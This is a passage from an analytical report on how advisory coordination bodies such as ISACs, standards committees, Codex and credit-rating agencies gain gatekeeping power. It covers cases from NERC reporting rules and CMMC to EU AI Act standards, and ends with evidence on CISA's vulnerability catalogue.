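Even before 2018, large utilities had to tell NERC about cyberattacks that endangered the reliability of the grid. FERC thought this missed too much, and proposed that they report a wider range of incidents through the E-ISAC. EEI and NRECA, the trade associations for investor-owned utilities and rural electric cooperatives, objected that voluntary sharing already covered much of this, and asked FERC to work out what information would be useful before demanding more. Bill Lawrence, who ran the E-ISAC, was uneasy too, and warned that utilities might look less hard for problems they would have to report.

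FERC ordered the reporting requirement in July 2018. The resulting standard, in force since 2021, requires utilities to report certain incidents, including some failed attempts to break in, to both the E-ISAC and CISA. NERC can fine a utility that does not report. Although NERC keeps the E-ISAC separate from its enforcement staff, the centre now receives some reports because utilities face enforcement if they don't send them.

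A utility can still decline to join the E-ISAC, but it must report these incidents to the center. The E-ISAC still asks for many other reports that are voluntary, and the E-ISAC (2026) guide for members lists drones near power stations, cut wires, gunfire and graffiti. The E-ISAC receives some of the compulsory reports but does not decide whether a utility may operate, and NERC's enforcement staff hold the power over utilities.

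### Why most centres have stayed optional

Most ISACs have no such host and no such mail. The clearest evidence that their members are free to leave is that thousands of local governments left the ISAC for states and localities when it lost its federal money and fees went up. By contrast, a licensee usually has to pay higher fees to keep operating legally.

When officials made reporting compulsory in other industries, they generally had companies report to a government agency. Before the Colonial Pipeline attack, the pipeline's owner had declined several offers of a voluntary security assessment from the Transportation Security Administration, according to CSC 2.0. The agency responded to the attack with an emergency directive that required pipeline companies to report incidents to CISA. It could have routed the reports through the oil and gas industry's own ISAC, as FERC did with the utilities.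 Congress also chose CISA to receive reports under the national reporting law it passed in 2022. These decisions left the ISACs with less information than they might have had and no reporting violations to punish.

The centres that gained influence got it from a regulator. A centre's age and the quality of its alerts seem to have mattered little. The banks' ISAC is the oldest, but its alerts alone never obliged a bank to join. How much influence a centre has depends on how many ways there are to satisfy the regulator. Because the FDA accepted any suitable sharing organisation, a device maker that fell out with one could join another. If the FDA had named a single organisation, that organisation's membership committee would have decided which makers could skip a federal report.

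## Standards bodies: when law and contracts refer to voluntary rules

Standards committees gain influence when someone else attaches a consequence to their work. The sharing organisations for medical devices gained influence the same way, but this happens far more often to standards committees. The committee gets no new formal power, but changing one sentence in its standard can then keep a product off the market.

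### How a standard gains force

A state can require in its building code that hotel fire sprinklers be fitted according to an existing standard. This is called incorporation by reference. The law cites the standard instead of repeating it, and the standard becomes as binding as if legislators had copied it into the law. American federal agencies have done this thousands of times. They must cite a particular edition, so a committee cannot change federal law by revising its standard, but builders may have to follow an outdated edition until the agency replaces it.

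A law can also offer a presumption of conformity, which works much like the English guidance on staircases. Officials assume that sprinklers built to the standard are safe enough, and an owner who prefers another design has to prove that it works. Most owners will follow the standard, because arguing with officials costs more than buying sprinklers that meet it.

Even if no law requires the standard, a hotel chain can demand it in its building contracts, as shops demand the UL mark on toasters, and the chain's insurer can charge more for hotels that don't meet it. If a guest is hurt in a fire, her lawyer will ask why the owner ignored a well-known standard. An American jury usually does not have to treat that as carelessness, but few owners would want to defend it in court.

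The committee does not control how laws and contracts use its standard, and it may not like the result. For example, a town may apply the standard to a guest house when the engineers who wrote it had a 30-storey hotel in mind.

### From a NIST guide to a defence contract

The US defence programme Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) shows how a guide can become a condition of entry, and how abruptly a customer can change its mind.

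In 2015 NIST, the measurement agency that now houses CAISI, published Special Publication 800-171, which explains how to protect sensitive but unclassified government information, such as a drawing of an aircraft part, on computers the government does not own. NIST cannot inspect or punish contractors. NIST (2020) described Revision 2, the version that defence contracts use, as a set of "recommended security requirements". There are 110 of them, such as asking for a second proof of identity at login. But NIST intended agencies to make the requirements binding by putting them into contracts.

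The Pentagon did so within months. It rewrote standard contract clause 252.204-7012 and gave contractors until the end of 2017 to meet NIST's requirements. The clause referred to whichever version was current when the Pentagon invited bids, so NIST could have changed the duties of every new contractor by publishing a revision. When NIST was about to release Revision 3 in 2024, the Pentagon told its contracting officers to keep using Revision 2.

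For years hardly anyone checked whether contractors complied. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025) acknowledged that the clause gave the Pentagon no way to verify a firm's security before awarding a contract. Firms assessed themselves. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit with the exclusive right to accredit CMMC's private assessors, says firms under-reported and misreported the results. It has an interest in saying this, because it would have little to do if the Pentagon trusted self-assessment. But it admits that its own self-assessment was less rigorous than the outside assessments that followed.

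CMMC added the missing check after Congress told the Pentagon to develop a consistent security framework for contractors. Following several years of rule-making, a new condition on contract awards took effect in November 2025. If a contract carries a CMMC requirement, a contracting officer may award it only to a bidder with a current status, at the right level, in a Pentagon database. Level 1 covers 15 basic requirements and Level 2 covers all 110. At Level 2, some firms may assess themselves, while those with more sensitive information would have to hire an accredited assessor. Government staff assess the few firms at Level 3.

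The Pentagon planned to introduce the programme in four phases, each starting a year after the last.

| Phase | Planned start | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment | In force |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Certification by a private assessor for some Level 2 work | Suspended |
| 3 | 10 November 2027 | Government assessment for Level 3 work | Suspended |
| 4 | 10 November 2028 | The requirements in all contracts that involve protected information, apart from purchases of off-the-shelf goods | Suspended |

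The Department of Defense estimated that the rule would cover 337,968 firms, of which 229,818 are small. The estimate is rough. Officials began with 28,164 firms that had won relevant contracts and assumed two bidders for every contract. They then assumed five subcontractors for every bidder, because the department does not track subcontractors. Only some of these firms would need an outside assessor, including an estimated 8,350 medium and large ones, according to JD Supra. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) notes that universities with defence research faced the same deadline. By August 2026 the Cyber AB counted more than 110 assessment firms and more than 1,100 certified assessors, who had certified about 2,000 contractors.

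On 13 July 2026, four months before Phase 2 was due, the department (which now calls itself the Department of War) suspended it. Officials cited the cost to small firms and a shortage of assessors, according to the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026). The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) also required contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from existing contracts. More than 1,100 organisations and individuals responded to the review that followed, and over half of them supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). By late October the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for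 DoD with CMMC* (2026). Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements and assess themselves.

The suspension shows that the Pentagon holds the power. NIST controls the wording, but the Pentagon decides which wording applies, who checks compliance and whether a firm that fails can bid. By the tests used earlier, this is deliberate expansion rather than mission creep, because Congress asked for a framework and the Pentagon published its rules for comment.

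Still, a customer that drops a requirement cannot entirely undo its effects. Most defence firms in a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, already had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. These firms may be keener on certification than most. But a large contractor can still ask its suppliers for a certificate, and a firm that has paid for one will want it to remain useful.

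People also read a guide differently when they can fail an assessment based on it. NIST had recommended that organisations think about their risks. The Cyber AB, the scheme's accreditor, had to meet the same 110 requirements and complained of writing risk assessments to suit "assessor keyword requirements".

### When a committee member has a competitor

When a standard determines who can sell a product, every seller has a reason to sit on the committee that writes it. The clearest American example comes from the boiler industry.

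The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a boiler safety code, which 46 states and all but one Canadian province had adopted. One paragraph of the code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel, a much smaller company, sold one with a built-in time delay, and in early 1971 it won an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, from McDonnell & Miller.

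John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a cut-off with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, so he answered a question he had helped to write. His answer implied that a delay was dangerous, and it went out on ASME's letterhead with a staff member's signature. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device broke the code.

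Hydrolevel found out and complained to ASME in 1972. By then James was chairman of the subcommittee. He stayed out of its discussion of the complaint but helped draft a key sentence in the reply.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law, six to three, although the society had gained nothing from the scheme and its leaders had not approved it. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that customers had believed the letter because it came from ASME, and that a society that lends its name to volunteers is best placed to stop them from abusing it. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, thought it unfair to make a non-profit pay triple damages for something it had neither known about nor profited from, and he feared for other societies that rely on volunteers. His worry is reasonable, but without liability ASME would have had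 much less reason to ask why a chairman could answer such letters alone.

James and Hardin only needed to control the answer to a question about the code, without changing its text. Answering the question drew far less attention than a proposed amendment would have.

A few years later, steel companies won a vote on a different code without breaking the rules. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt almost unchanged. In 1980 its members voted on whether to allow plastic as well as steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. One of the association's expert panels had already approved the change. Steel producers, led by Allied Tube & Conduit, signed up 230 new members to vote against it and spent more than $100,000 on fees and travel. Allied Tube's recruits included its sales agents and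 the wife of a sales director. Few recruits had the technical papers, none spoke against the proposal, and their leaders directed them by walkie-talkie and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

The maker of the plastic conduit appealed to the NFPA's board, which let the vote stand because nobody had violated the rules. A jury later awarded the company $3.8 million in damages, before they were tripled. Allied Tube argued that because so many governments would adopt the code, it had in effect been lobbying them, which antitrust law permits. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), seven justices disagreed. They reasoned that an association of people with financial interests in the outcome is not a legislature, even if legislatures routinely adopt its code, and that the steel companies had helped make the decision themselves. Justice Byron White warned in dissent that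 the ruling would make companies afraid to help write standards.

Both lawsuits happened because an injured competitor had enough at stake to sue. A homeowner who paid a little more for steel conduit had no comparable reason to sue, and nobody represented him at the meeting.

### Codex and the hormone vote

Governments compete over standards too. Two United Nations agencies created the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963 to write food standards, such as limits on how much pesticide may remain on an apple. Countries didn't have to follow these standards, so a government that disliked a proposal could accept a compromise in the meeting and ignore it at home.

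That changed on 1 January 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) began operating and its new agreement on food safety rules took effect. National rules that conform to Codex standards are now presumed lawful. A country may keep stricter rules, but it must be able to justify them scientifically if another country brings a case.

The European Union had banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States wanted to sell it there. In 1991 Codex refused to adopt limits for hormone residues in meat that would have implied treated beef could be safe. In mid-1995, with the trade agreement in force, supporters tried again, and the limits passed by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The United States and Canada then brought cases against the European ban. The WTO panel relied on the new Codex standards and considered the size of the majority irrelevant.

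In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body held that the panel had gone too far in treating Codex standards as binding, and that Europe could aim for greater safety. Europe still lost, because it had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. It kept the ban and accepted American and Canadian tariffs on its exports, so even after the ruling the standard did not open the European market.

The episode did change how much a Codex vote mattered. The trade agreement's negotiators had chosen Codex partly because its standards represented scientific agreement among governments. Once those standards could decide trade disputes, governments had more reason to fight over them, and agreement became harder to reach. In 2012, the commission adopted limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 votes to 67.

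### Credit ratings: removing a text from the law

Regulators used the opinions of credit rating agencies in the same way, although these agencies do not write standards. Agencies such as Moody's and S&P grade how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA downwards. In the 1930s, American bank regulators began using these grades to restrict banks from holding risky bonds. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies into its rules for brokers, and other regulators copied the phrase. By 2001, after several mergers, only three recognised agencies were left.

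Frank Partnoy, a law professor, argued in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) that credit rating agencies were selling a "regulatory license". If a fund may buy only highly rated bonds, a company that wants the fund's money has to buy a rating, even if nobody believes it. This would explain why the agencies' business kept growing even though bond prices often moved before the ratings did. The usual view was that agencies depended on their reputations, so an agency with poor ratings would lose customers. Reputation surely mattered too, since investors had paid for ratings long before any regulator mentioned them. But Partnoy's argument gained many supporters after 2007, when huge numbers of mortgage securities rated AAA collapsed.

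Congress accepted much of it. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 ordered federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and find other ways to assess whether a borrower is creditworthy. Banks, for example, now have to judge for themselves whether a bond's issuer has adequate capacity to pay.

A separate provision, which took effect at once, exposed rating agencies to lawsuits if a company quoted their ratings in the documents it files when selling bonds. The agencies refused to let companies quote them. But the SEC's own rules required ratings in the documents for some bonds backed by car loans and similar debts, so within a day the agencies' refusal had stopped sales of those bonds. Sales resumed after the SEC promised Ford's finance company, and then everyone else, that it would not enforce the requirement.

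The longer-term results are mixed. The three largest agencies still issue about 95 per cent of ratings. State insurance regulators, who were not bound by the federal law, still use them, and many private investment contracts still refer to them. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that after the act agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and that their downgrades gave investors less information, as if the agencies were protecting themselves from blame. Removing ratings from federal rules ended a legal privilege, but investors kept using them, as they had for decades, and officials who had relied on them had to find a substitute.

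### European harmonised standards

The European Union bases much of its product law on a presumption of conformity. Since 1985, its laws on many goods have set out only essential requirements, such as that a toy must not poison a child. The Commission, the EU's executive, asks private European standards organisations to write the details. If it is satisfied with the result, it publishes a reference to the text in the EU's Official Journal. A toy that meets this "harmonised standard" is then presumed to comply with the essential requirements the standard covers in every member country.

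Lawyers long disagreed about whether such a standard was law. The EU's Court of Justice considered the question in a case about a youth centre in Dublin, which James Elliott Construction had built on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The rock contained pyrite, which swells, and the building cracked. The builder spent about €1.55 million on repairs and sued. The contract called for rock that met a national version of a harmonised standard, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the European court to interpret the standard, which it could do only if the standard was part of EU law. In 2016 the court ruled that it was, even though a private body had written it, because the Commission had requested it, supervised it and given it legal effect by publishing the reference.

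Because the ruling implied that it was answerable for these texts, the Commission began to check standards more strictly before publishing references to them. Industry groups complained of a backlog. A manufacturer could have a finished standard, written by its own industry's experts, and still lack the presumption because the reference had not been published.

It also raised the question of whether people should have to pay to read the law. The non-profits Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused because the organisations that write standards earn money by selling them. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in free access to the law outweighed this commercial interest, but it did not abolish copyright in standards. Public.Resource.Org had won a narrower victory in the United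 States in 2023, when the D.C. Circuit held that posting standards that agencies had incorporated into law was fair use.

Sales of standards help to pay for the committees. If people can read harmonised standards free, the money must come from elsewhere, most likely from governments or the companies whose products the standards cover, and either could gain influence over the text. The worldwide organisations ISO and IEC, whose work forms the basis of many European standards, have since challenged the Commission in court over the release of documents containing their material.

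### Standards for the EU AI Act

The EU used the same method in its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, must manage risks, use suitable data and allow for human oversight, among other things. Harmonised standards are supposed to specify how much of each is enough. If a company follows the standards, its system will be presumed to comply.

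For some products, the committee that writes the standards will also determine whether companies need outside approval. A company selling high-risk biometric software, such as facial recognition software, may assess its own product if it has fully applied harmonised standards. If the standards do not exist, or the company has not fully applied them, an outside body must approve the product.

In May 2023 the Commission asked the European organisations CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, but their joint committee missed the deadline. The first draft it released for public comment, on how a company should manage quality, came out on 30 October 2025. That month CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up the work by letting a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts and by skipping the final formal vote on a standard if the earlier vote was favourable. Skipping that vote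 removes a chance to object to standards that will matter far more than most.

The joint committee's membership was already a cause for concern. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. Companies do know most about how these systems work, and national standards bodies must also approve the text. But engineers have no special authority to decide how much bias in a hiring tool is acceptable, which is a different kind of question from how thick a pipe should be.

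The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, largely because the standards were not ready. For systems such as hiring software, the new date would be December 2027 at the latest. Companies could in theory have complied without the standards, which are voluntary. The act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards organisations fail to deliver, but it would then have to find the expertise it had asked the committees to provide.

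## Why coordination bodies gain power to approve

The European Commission could not easily write its own AI standards, because the people who knew enough sat on the committees it had asked to write them. That dependence is the starting point of a broader explanation for why advisory bodies become gatekeepers. It has five premises:

1. The body holds information or skill that nobody else has.
2. Regulators, buyers and insurers need a rule for their own decisions, and they adopt the body's output.
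3. After a crisis, people blame officials more for what they let through than for what they held back.
4. Adding a power to an existing body costs less than founding a new one.
5. The body gains money and standing from its new role, so it seldom refuses.

If all five are true, a gatekeeper can appear without anybody planning one, because each person involved only has to make the convenient choice.

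### How well the premises hold up

Legislators who lack the expertise to draft a policy often delegate the fact-finding (Lupia and McCubbins 1994). CERT, the ISACs and the standards committees had knowledge that governments lacked. CFIUS fits this pattern less well. Its members were officials from departments that already dealt with defence and trade, and most of its private information comes from companies' filings, which companies had little reason to make before the committee gained its 1988 powers.

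The evidence is best that governments adopt a coordination body's output. The Pentagon put NIST's guide into contracts, the FDA rewarded membership of sharing organisations, and states copied the engineers' boiler code into law. Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, based on interviews with 135 officials, company lawyers, campaigners and others, found several reasons why companies follow an agency's guidance even though it isn't binding. Some need a permit from the agency. Others face constant inspection and want its goodwill, or fear an expensive enforcement case. Many also employ compliance officers, whose careers benefit from good relations with regulators.

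Parrillo also explains why officials rarely make exceptions. Suppose a state lets one hotel install an unusual sprinkler system. Rival hotels will complain of favouritism or ask for the same treatment, and staff must spend time judging each request. Refusing everybody is easier, so officials end up never waiving a text that they are allowed to waive. Parrillo studied agencies' own guidance, but the same pressures should apply when an agency borrows a committee's text.

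The premise about blame has a mathematical version. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, models a regulator that watches trials of a new drug and must decide when to approve it. The harm it has observed by time *t* is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where μ is the drug's true rate of harm, σ is the amount of noise in the trials, and z(t) is a random term with mean zero and variance *t*. Dividing by *t* gives an estimate of μ whose variance is σ²/t, so the regulator's estimate improves the longer it waits. It can always approve later, but approving a dangerous drug damages its reputation in a way that is hard to undo. It therefore keeps waiting even after the drug's benefits seem to outweigh its dangers, until the gain from approval also exceeds the value of learning more.

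Carpenter assumes that regulators guard their reputations this way. The history of CFIUS suggests they have reason to, since the Dubai ports dispute was about a deal the committee had cleared. But crises do not always lead to a power to approve. After SolarWinds and the Colonial Pipeline attack, Congress required companies to file reports but left them free to operate. Regulators can also be blamed for being too strict. In the 1980s AIDS and cancer patients attacked the FDA for keeping drugs from them, and the agency gave some patients early access and began to accept fewer trials, according to an Asterisk review of Carpenter's later work. Those patients knew what they were waiting for, but people who would have benefited from a product nobody has heard of can't organise to demand it.

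New powers tend to go to existing bodies. Reagan delegated his 1988 authority to CFIUS, and Congress chose CISA to receive compulsory incident reports. But politicians also create new bodies when they want to. In 1970 they moved air pollution rules from the Public Health Service to the new EPA, and for CMMC the Pentagon used a non-profit set up to accredit assessors instead of asking NIST to do it. The ease of using an existing body explains who receives a power better than it explains why the power is created.

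The weakest part of this explanation is the claim that coordination bodies welcome new powers. NERC did ask Congress to make its rules enforceable, and company fees helped the FDA more than double its staff between 2008 and 2019. But the head of the electricity industry's ISAC was uneasy about compulsory reports, and critics in Congress thought CFIUS too timid. The explanation requires only that bodies accept new powers, and most did.

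### Did legislators plan it?

A rival explanation is that elected politicians wanted gatekeepers and designed them. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argue in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989) that politicians cannot watch every decision an agency makes, so they choose its procedures in advance, such as what evidence it must consider, and rely on the people the law was meant to help to complain if the agency strays. On this view, a lack of hearings doesn't prove that an agency has escaped control, a point Weingast and Moran also make in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*.

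Deliberate design accounts well for the main statutes in these histories, but not for the steps that officials took between them.

McCubbins and his co-authors also give a reason why such steps tend to last. Suppose a law needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. The House wants a committee to review every foreign purchase of at least 10 per cent of a company, the Senate prefers 30 per cent and the president 50. They settle on 30, but the committee starts reviewing purchases of 20 per cent. The House prefers 20 to 30, so it will block any bill to restore the original deal.

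If the committee goes as low as 5 per cent, all three will want to raise the figure. But the House, whose ideal is 10, will reject anything above 15, which would be further from its ideal than 5 is. The three therefore agree on a figure between 10 and 15, and the committee has still permanently moved the law. The example leaves out veto overrides and trades involving other issues, and the three authors acknowledge that repeated dealings complicate the result. Even so, it shows how a power can survive even though most of those who made the original law would not have voted for it.

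Evidence also suggests that procedures control agencies less than this theory requires. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined public comments on a reform of how Medicare, the American health programme for older people, pays doctors. The agency in charge responded more to doctors who expected cuts than to the people the reform was supposed to help, though Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways.

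### Did companies want barriers against rivals?

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that any industry with enough political power will try to control who may enter it. By then, the board that regulated American airlines had not allowed any new major carrier since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways.

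In the boiler and conduit cases, established companies used a safety code against a competitor, which resembles Stigler's examples, but the codes already had legal force by then. In other cases, the companies subject to a new power mostly opposed it, as VPN providers did in India and many American firms did with the reporting rule.

Sam Peltzman, another economist of regulation, accepts this limit in ProMarket (2021). In his account, industries often resist the creation of a regulator and then play a large part in how it works. They also learn to deal with the existing rules, and changing the rules makes that knowledge worthless. An industry can therefore keep a barrier for years even if it might never have persuaded anyone to create it. In 1971 Peltzman worked on a White House plan to open railways and trucking to more competition. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, killed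 it, explaining that most members had truckers and a union branch in their districts. Ford took up the same cause as president in 1975, when failing railways had made the old rules expensive.

Large companies' success under a regulator doesn't show that they wanted one. In Carpenter's model, they do better even when the regulator is neutral. The regulator decides faster on their applications because it has dealt with them before, even if their safety record is worse than average, and they can survive a delay that would ruin a start-up.

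### Did the bodies seek power themselves?

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter credits the FDA's influence mainly to the reputation it built for competence and vigilance. The agency began in 1906 with rules on labelling and purity and could act only after a drug was on sale. It was already asking for more authority in 1937, when a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress let it approve drugs for safety.

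In 1962, a bill the FDA had helped draft was stuck in Congress. Staff of Senator Estes Kefauver's subcommittee leaked a story to the *Washington Post* about Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who had refused to approve thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects abroad. The story ran in July, President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and Congress passed the bill in October. The agency's allies chose which story the public heard instead of simply waiting for the public to blame someone.

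Reputation also helps to explain CERT, which had to earn credibility because it had nothing else to rely on. It explains CFIUS poorly, since most of the pressure for more power came from Congress. A body can also lose its reputation without losing its powers. Companies still needed the FDA's approval after the share of Americans who thought it did a good or excellent job on drug safety and effectiveness fell from 61 per cent in 2000 to 36 per cent in 2006. The fall followed the agency's slow response to evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks.

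### Did officials use threats to avoid making rules?

Some officials issue warnings instead of making formal rules. *Agency Threats* (Wu, 2011) defends this practice when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear. A formal rule may last for years after the assumptions behind it prove wrong, while doing nothing lets companies set their own practices. Officials can issue a warning quickly and drop it later. One of the paper's examples is a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, chairman of the FCC, told internet providers to respect four freedoms of their users. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. The company agreed to stop and paid $15,000 without admitting that the FCC had any authority over the matter.

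Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, calls this a false choice, because an agency that lacks facts can hold an inquiry. He also argues that a mistaken threat does as much harm as a mistaken rule if companies obey it. Wu anticipates this objection by noting that companies may ignore a threat, but then it is hard to see why an agency would make one. Brito's best example is the FDA's warning letters. The FDA has sometimes advised government buyers to avoid a company until the company dealt with the complaint, and when companies sued, the FDA argued that they had sued too early. A regulator might still prefer Wu's method in an emergency, but the method leaves little for a court or the public to examine. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, adds that officials often make such threats in private.

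Threats also explain some of the steps that officials took on their own, but little else in these histories. A 2025 report by the US Senate's commerce committee, under its Republican chairman Ted Cruz, accused the Biden administration of using CISA to press social media companies to suppress speech, according to Reason's *Bipartisan JAWBONE Act Targets Government Censorship Threats* (2026). The accusation came from the administration's opponents, although Cruz also criticised the Trump administration for pressing the broadcaster ABC. But standards committees have no means of threatening anyone, and Parrillo's interviews suggest that companies usually comply even when no official intends to force them.

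### The bodies that stayed advisory

Every explanation so far is weakened by selection bias. People study CFIUS because it became powerful, but they rarely write about committees that gave advice for 30 years and then closed. If those committees also had rare expertise, then expertise alone does not explain why others became gatekeepers.

There is some evidence on how often coordination bodies become gatekeepers. FERC's order for compulsory reports concerned only one of the many ISACs. For every successful internet standard, hundreds are hardly used, according to *There Are No Standards Police* (Nottingham, 2024). A proper test would list every coordination body that governments and industries founded in some period, including those that no longer exist, and count how many became gatekeepers. Without such a count, the histories can show how the change happens but not how likely it is.

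The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is an exception because it has remained advisory despite its importance. Since 1986, it has written many of the standards that let computers exchange data over the internet. It has the expertise, and people use its standards worldwide. The first two premises therefore hold about as well as they could, but nobody needs the IETF's permission to sell a router or open a website.

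The IETF has also refused a larger role. Around 1999, some members of a group working on internet telephone equipment asked whether to build in wiretapping features, which the law often required of ordinary telephone companies. The IETF's leaders put the question to everyone. Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list about it, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington, where few supported the idea and many abstained. IETF (2000) declined to consider wiretapping requirements, explaining that laws differed too much between countries and that the extra complexity would make communications less secure. It also warned that people use effective tools for purposes their designers did not intend.

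Several things seem to have protected the IETF:

- **It does not judge products.** Alvestrand (2004), in *A Mission Statement for the IETF*, describes a standard as instructions for anyone who chooses to follow it, with no attempt to police its use. The IETF therefore has no favourable decision to withhold from a particular company.
- **Its mistakes are cheap.** Companies can ignore a bad standard. Nottingham argues that if they had to adopt whatever the IETF approved, businesses and governments would fight much harder to control it, which is what happened at Codex once its standards mattered in trade disputes.
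- **It has little to gain.** It has no members, dues or board of directors, according to a draft introduction by ten Oever and Moriarty, so a new power would not bring in more membership fees.
- **It has written limits.** Alvestrand's statement tells it to stay out of subjects where it lacks competence and not to take over other organisations' standards.

The IETF's worldwide reach probably also helped protect it from becoming a gatekeeper, since no single government could easily give it powers. But Codex is also international, and a trade agreement still gave its standards legal weight. One case is not enough to tell which protection mattered most.

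The IETF also has power, because a website that ignores the standards browsers follow will not work for most visitors. In *Technical Standards Bodies are Regulators*, Nottingham (2023) prefers to think of such bodies as regulators. Much of the IETF's protection against becoming a gatekeeper depends on legislatures' restraint, since they could make one of its standards compulsory at any time. Nottingham's *Bridging the Gap Between Standards and Policy* (2025) recommends that lawmakers wait until companies have adopted a standard before referring to it. It also describes a European Commission proposal for a separate forum to decide how existing internet standards should serve European policy, so that engineers would not have to.

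### Conditions to check in a new body

The histories and the IETF's exception suggest six conditions under which a new coordination body is likely to gain gatekeeping power.

| Condition | What to check |
|---|---|
| It judges particular cases | Does it give findings about a named company, product, substance or deal, or only publish general advice? |
| Somebody with power needs those findings | Can a regulator, large buyer or insurer refuse people, while lacking the skill to judge them itself? |
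| There is no substitute | How many other bodies or methods would satisfy the same regulator or buyer? |
| Critics attack only leniency | After the last public failure, did anyone speak for the people whom delay harms? |
| One authority can enlarge its role | Could a single minister, agency or host organisation add a duty without a new law? |
| Nothing makes it refuse | Does its charter name tasks it will not take, does its income rise with its caseload, and has it ever turned a task down? |

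The first three conditions matter most. The IETF does not judge particular products, most ISACs have no regulator that depends on them, and researchers who dislike CERT/CC's schedule can publish a flaw themselves. The other three probably affect how quickly a body gains power and how far that power extends.

A legislature can make a body a gatekeeper with one vote, whether or not the body meets the six conditions. NERC, for example, only wrote general rules until Congress arranged for it to judge individual utilities. The conditions are meant to explain how bodies gain power without such a decision. An observer could test them by recording which ones a body meets when it opens and checking ten years later whether people can still ignore its advice. The explanation would need to change if bodies that met all six conditions were still easy to ignore, or if bodies that met none had become gatekeepers.

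## What the change does: evidence on benefits and costs

Making a rule compulsory should change what people do. Researchers can measure that change best in computer security, where the same deadline is mandatory for some organisations and advisory for others, and on the electricity grid, where utilities followed similar rules before and after fines were introduced. Most of the costs are harder to measure because they leave no record, as when a rule deters an investor from making an offer.

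### Fixing the flaws on CISA's list

Federal agencies must fix the flaws in CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) by a deadline, while everyone else may treat the list as advice. In *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, Edwards (2024) measured how quickly organisations acted on it. He used internet scans by his employer, Bitsight, which rates other organisations' security. The scans covered more than a million organisations and about a fifth of the listed flaws. He used a method from medicine that can estimate how long patients take to recover even if some are still ill when the study ends.

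Half of the listed flaws disappeared within 174 days of detection, against 621 days for other flaws. Much of that gap arises because nearly 60 per cent of the listed flaws were critical, compared with 30 per cent of the others, and companies fix critical flaws faster anyway. Organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones, but listing made almost no difference for flaws of medium severity. CISA also lists a flaw only after attackers have started to use it, so some companies may be reacting to news of the attacks.

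Comparing federal agencies with everyone else gives better evidence about the deadline, because both groups faced the same flaws. Agencies fixed 63 per cent more of them on time, a difference of about 15 percentage points. Of the critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6 per cent on time and everyone else fixed 34.2 per cent. Size may explain part of the gap, since Edwards also found that large organisations fix flaws faster than small ones.

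CISA's own figures are consistent with this. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, by CISA officials Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, reported that the share of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more fell by 72 per cent at agencies bound by the directive, and by 31 per cent at state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service but had no duty to act. The difference is a rough estimate of the duty's effect. It could be too low, because organisations that volunteer for scanning are probably more careful than most, or too high, if the agencies started with more old flaws to clear.

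The officials also estimated that being on the list speeds up repairs by nine days on average, or 36 days for internet-facing machines, far less than Edwards's 447. An average of completed repairs leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed, which may explain some of the disagreement.

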